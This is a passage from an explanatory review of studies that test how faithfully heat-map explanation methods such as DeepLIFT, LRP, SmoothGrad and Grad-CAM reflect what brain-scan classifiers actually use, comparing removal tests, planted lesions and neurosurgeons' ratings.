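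The researchers tested nine explanation methods by setting the voxels each method ranked highest to zero and counting how many it took for accuracy to fall to chance. It took fewer voxels with integrated gradients, gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and a version of DeepLIFT based on SHAP. The researchers judged the other four methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a guided version of Grad-CAM) less faithful because they required more.

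They also compared the maps with what was known about brain activity, using a standard statistical analysis of the same scans and a tool that summarises findings from 13,459 publications. The four methods that had done worse in the removal test agreed better with known activity than the others.

Thomas and colleagues explain this by noting that neighbouring voxels respond similarly. Suppose 100 voxels respond together when someone sees a face, and the network uses only ten of them because the others add no new information. A map that is faithful to the network marks only those ten, so it agrees less well with a map of known activity, which marks all 100.

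The removal test also favours some methods because it replaces voxel values with zero. Suppose one voxel has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 5, and another has a value of 3 and a gradient of 1. Setting the first to zero changes the score by roughly 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and setting the second to zero changes it by roughly 3. Plain gradients rank the first voxel higher, but gradient × input ranks the second higher and so predicts the test result better. All five leading methods use the voxel's value in some way. Han and colleagues found the same split on life-expectancy data, where the order of the methods changed when they added random noise instead of using zeros.

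Zero is at least meaningful in these maps because it stands for no measured response, so the test shows which responses the networks needed. It doesn't show that gradients incorrectly measure the effect of a small change in a response.

*NormMoX* (2026), which presents a system for classifying autism, gives zero a clear meaning in another way. The system takes 185 structural measurements of a person's brain and 136 correlations between the activity of different brain networks, and expresses each as a deviation from a typical brain. A researcher can therefore "remove" an abnormality by resetting its value to zero. The proposed fidelity measure is the fall in AUC after such resets. This avoids black patches, but *NormMoX* also uses the typical brain as the reference for integrated gradients, so the test suits that method particularly well.

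### Sixteen methods and six neurosurgeons

Doctors' opinions of heat maps can differ widely from the results of fidelity tests. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) trained networks to distinguish low-grade from high-grade gliomas, a kind of brain tumour. Each patient had four types of MRI scan, and the networks' average accuracy was 87.8%. They explained the networks' decisions with 16 methods and asked six neurosurgeons how closely the heat maps matched their own judgement.

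They also removed features from the most to the least important and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall when features were removed in random order. In a separate experiment, they planted artificial tumours in brain images and measured how much of each map's importance lay inside the tumour. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Lead over a random order in the removal test | Share of the map inside the planted tumour | Neurosurgeons' rating |
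|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Plain gradients | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.6 |

LIME did best of the 16 methods in the removal test, but the neurosurgeons rated it close to the bottom. They rated plain gradients at 0.6, although these did hardly better than a random order. The neurosurgeons also disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16), so their ratings are not a reliable measure even of plausibility.

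Jin and colleagues noticed that the doctors tended to assume the maps were faithful and accepted or rejected the classifier's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. This could be a reasonable way to catch errors if plausible maps usually came with correct predictions, so the researchers scored how well the maps matched the tumours and compared the scores for correct and incorrect predictions. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 16 methods, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor would probably not notice it.

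The planted tumours came in two shapes, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The shape always matched the label in one of the four scan types, T1C, and matched it 70% of the time in another, FLAIR. The other two types contained no useful information. A network could have learned to use T1C, FLAIR or both, so the researchers tested it on tumours whose shapes differed between the two. Its predictions nearly always matched the shape in T1C.

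This check makes the experiment more convincing because it shows which source of information the trained network used, not just which sources were available. The table gives the shares for the T1C part of each map. Guided backpropagation, the best of the 16 methods, placed slightly less than half of its importance inside the tumour.

LIME's results in the two tests do not necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different networks. The removal test used a three-dimensional network on real patients' scans, while the other test used a second network on two-dimensional images with planted tumours. Running both tests on the second network would have shown whether the removal test favours methods that find the planted tumour.

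### Artificial lesions on brain slices

An explanation method can also show the anatomy of the brain instead of what the network used. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, added two small round lesions to half of a set of images and trained networks to detect them. The backgrounds were slices of real brain scans in one version of the set and computer-generated noise cut to the shape of a brain in the other, with identical lesions in both. The networks' average accuracy was 94.2% on the brain slices and 98.3% on the noise.

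Guided backpropagation, DeConvNet and PatternNet largely reproduced the background. A doctor might think such a map showed in detail which tissue the network had examined. Plain gradients did relatively well on both backgrounds. One form of layer-wise relevance propagation did well on brain slices but less well on noise, so a test on one kind of image may not predict how well a method performs on another.

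Plain gradients, that form of layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on the brain slices. Budding and colleagues call these lesions spurious, but the maps may still have been faithful, because a natural spot in the tissue could have raised the network's score for "lesion" without changing its classification. Erasing the spot and rerunning the network would show whether it raised the score. The numerical scores for the maps cover only images with lesions, because the measures need a correct map with both lesion and background pixels.

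The lesions were so small that almost every method scored high on a common measure of overlap, the AUC for ranking lesion pixels above background pixels. Each lesion was 10 pixels across, and together they covered about 157 of the image's 26,880 pixels. If a map ranked 1,000 background pixels above all the lesion pixels and the rest below them, its AUC would be 0.96, even though its 1,000 brightest pixels would all be wrong. The researchers therefore preferred two measures that focus on the brightest pixels.

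Oliveira and colleagues also used synthetic lesions in a 2024 benchmark of how a network's pre-training affects the quality of explanations of MRI classifiers. Synthetic lesions make the right answer easy to define, but a network that detects them may work quite differently from one that detects subtle natural changes.

### Planting a target without changing the scan

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used unaltered structural brain scans from about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They looked for quantities that a network could predict from only one known part of the brain, so they did not need to add artificial lesions.

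The network had to predict the real volume of the hippocampus minus the volume expected from many measurements of other brain structures. If the expected volume is 4.0 units and the real volume is 3.7, the network has to predict −0.3. The researchers did not use the real volume alone because people with large brains tend to have a large hippocampus, so a network could estimate its volume from the rest of the brain.

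To check the method, the researchers blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks. The networks explained 72% of the variation in corrected hippocampal volume with whole scans, but only 4% without the hippocampus. The results were similar for most of the ten regions, but the networks still explained 31% of the variation for the brain stem even with it blanked out.

The next table shows the results for eight targets. A map "found" a target if the target was among the map's three brightest regions. A "false alarm" means that something more than two centimetres outside the target was brighter than nearly everything in and around the target. The columns for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) show one of the four versions the researchers tested.

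| Corrected measurement | Found by Grad-CAM | Found by SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pallidum | 71% | 99% | 28% | 1% |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0% | 99% | 98% | 4% |
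| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 83% | 22% |
| Area of the orbital gyrus | 68% | 99% | 32% | 5% |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 61% | 99% | 22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM missed the putamen and the short insular gyrus in every case. Its maps are coarse, so Siegel and colleagues also tried earlier layers of the network, which give finer maps. With the next layer group, Grad-CAM found the hippocampus 65% of the time instead of 6%, but its detection rate for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%. No layer worked well for all the targets.

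LRP failed in a different way, by marking wide areas on both sides of the brain. It seemed to respond to strong contrasts, such as the edges of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. In a study of real patients, researchers could easily mistake this pattern for a disease that affects many regions. All four versions of LRP had this problem to some degree.

Most of these networks predicted a number rather than a class, so the researchers invented two diseases to test classification. For example, someone had the second disease if their corrected postcentral gyrus was relatively thick and their corrected hippocampus relatively small. The networks had accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80, while always answering "healthy" would have given about 0.75. SmoothGrad still did well on these tasks, and in a further test it was the best method at locating natural white matter lesions. The overall pattern was the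 same when the researchers repeated the experiments with a different type of network.

Siegel and colleagues then applied the methods to photographs with outlined objects. LRP and Grad-CAM now did well, and SmoothGrad did less well. They concluded that LRP and Grad-CAM had been designed and tuned for photographs. This is plausible, but the photographs had no planted ground truth, so the test measured only localisation.

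### Are the false alarms really false?

The correction that makes the hippocampus the only source of information also makes the rest of the brain useful to the network. To predict −0.3, the network has to compare the hippocampus's measurement of 3.7 units with the 4.0 expected from the rest of the brain. The rest of the brain is a suppressor variable, like the noise measurement *x*₂ in the example by Wilming and colleagues. It contains almost no information about the answer by itself, but it helps the network calculate the answer from the hippocampus.

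Removing the hippocampus from the scans and training a new network can't rule out that the original network also uses the rest of the brain. If the new network predicts poorly, the rest of the brain is not enough on its own. The original network could still combine it with the hippocampus, in which case removing either would make prediction fail.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that suppressors could explain some importance outside the target, but argue that medical explanations should prioritize regions with a direct and meaningful relation to what the network predicts. Doctors may want this, but it is a different requirement from faithfulness. A map that marked only the hippocampus could be medically useful and still leave out part of what the network used.

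Not all of LRP's false alarms can be dismissed for this reason. It tends to highlight strong contrasts, which is suspicious, and its versions had quite different false-alarm rates for the same target, ranging from 41% to 72% for hippocampal volume. These versions cannot all be equally right about the same network. To settle the question, one could replace a highlighted area outside the hippocampus with the same area from another person's scan and check whether the predicted volume changes.

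### Where the tests agree and clash

The next table shows how five methods did in the three largest comparisons. The middle columns repeat the lead over a random order and the share inside the planted tumour.

| Method | Thomas and colleagues, removal | Jin and colleagues, removal | Jin and colleagues, planted tumour | Siegel and colleagues, planted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | More faithful | 0.19 | 0.22 | Reliable |
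| Gradient × input | More faithful | 0.17 | 0.23 | Reliable |
| SmoothGrad | Less faithful | 0.29 | 0.03 | Reliable, and recommended |
| LRP | More faithful | Not tested | Not tested | Many false alarms |
| Grad-CAM | Guided version less faithful | 0.16 | 0.02 | Often missed the target |

DeepLIFT and gradient × input have the most consistent results. Both did well in the test on functional MRI and in the large planted test, and on planted tumours gradient × input came third and DeepLIFT fourth among the 16 methods. DeepLIFT also did well on the Alzheimer's scans. But Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad because it doesn't need a reference image. Gradient × input implicitly compares a scan with one in which every voxel is zero, and on their scans a zero has no useful medical meaning.

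The results for LRP conflict partly because the studies used different rules for passing relevance back through the network. Thomas and colleagues used the basic rule for the last layer and a rule that mildly favoured positive contributions elsewhere. The versions with many false alarms favoured positive contributions much more strongly. With the basic rule in every layer, LRP is the same as gradient × input, which did well in both studies. To judge a study's LRP maps, readers therefore need to know which rules it used.

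SmoothGrad's results differ even between two tests with planted ground truth. It found Siegel and colleagues' targets at least 99% of the time, but placed only 3% of its importance inside Jin and colleagues' tumours. The scoring may explain some of this difference. Suppose a tumour covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and a map gives each tumour pixel a value of 10 and every other pixel 0.5. The tumour then has 1,000 of the map's total of 5,950, or 17%, although it is by far the brightest part. Keeping only the brightest 1% of pixels raises its share to 100%. Siegel and colleagues smoothed their maps and kept only the brightest 1%, and they note that SmoothGrad needs such processing, so people who use raw SmoothGrad maps shouldn't expect the same reliability.

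The evidence on guided backpropagation is too mixed for a general verdict. It did best on Jin and colleagues' planted tumours but reproduced the background in Budding and colleagues' images. It did well in Thomas and colleagues' checks with random parameters, although it had failed the original version of these checks by Adebayo and colleagues.

Grad-CAM tied for best on breast scans with attention masking, but it did badly in both tests with planted ground truth. The breast classifier was a transformer, while most of the other networks were convolutional, which could explain the difference. The tests also differ in how precise a map must be. A coarse map can rank a scan's patches roughly correctly and do well on deletion, but fail to pick out one small structure among nearly 200 regions. Such a map might be useful for finding which side of a breast scan mattered, but it would be a poor guide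 to a small part of the brain.

Removal tests can be run on the classifier that a hospital plans to use, whereas planted tests need a classifier trained for an artificial task. SmoothGrad did well on the planted test with the corrected hippocampus, so it is a sensible candidate for explaining an Alzheimer's classifier, but that classifier may combine many regions in ways the test did not include. Removal tests can also mislead, because a badly chosen replacement value can hide a large difference, as the black patches did on the breast scans.

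None of these three comparisons included CLEAR Image, the method in the 2023 stroke study. Researchers could test it by using one of its atlas regions as a planted target. They would then check, on the same trained network, whether CLEAR Image ranks that region first and whether its equation correctly predicts the scores for held-out combinations of swaps.
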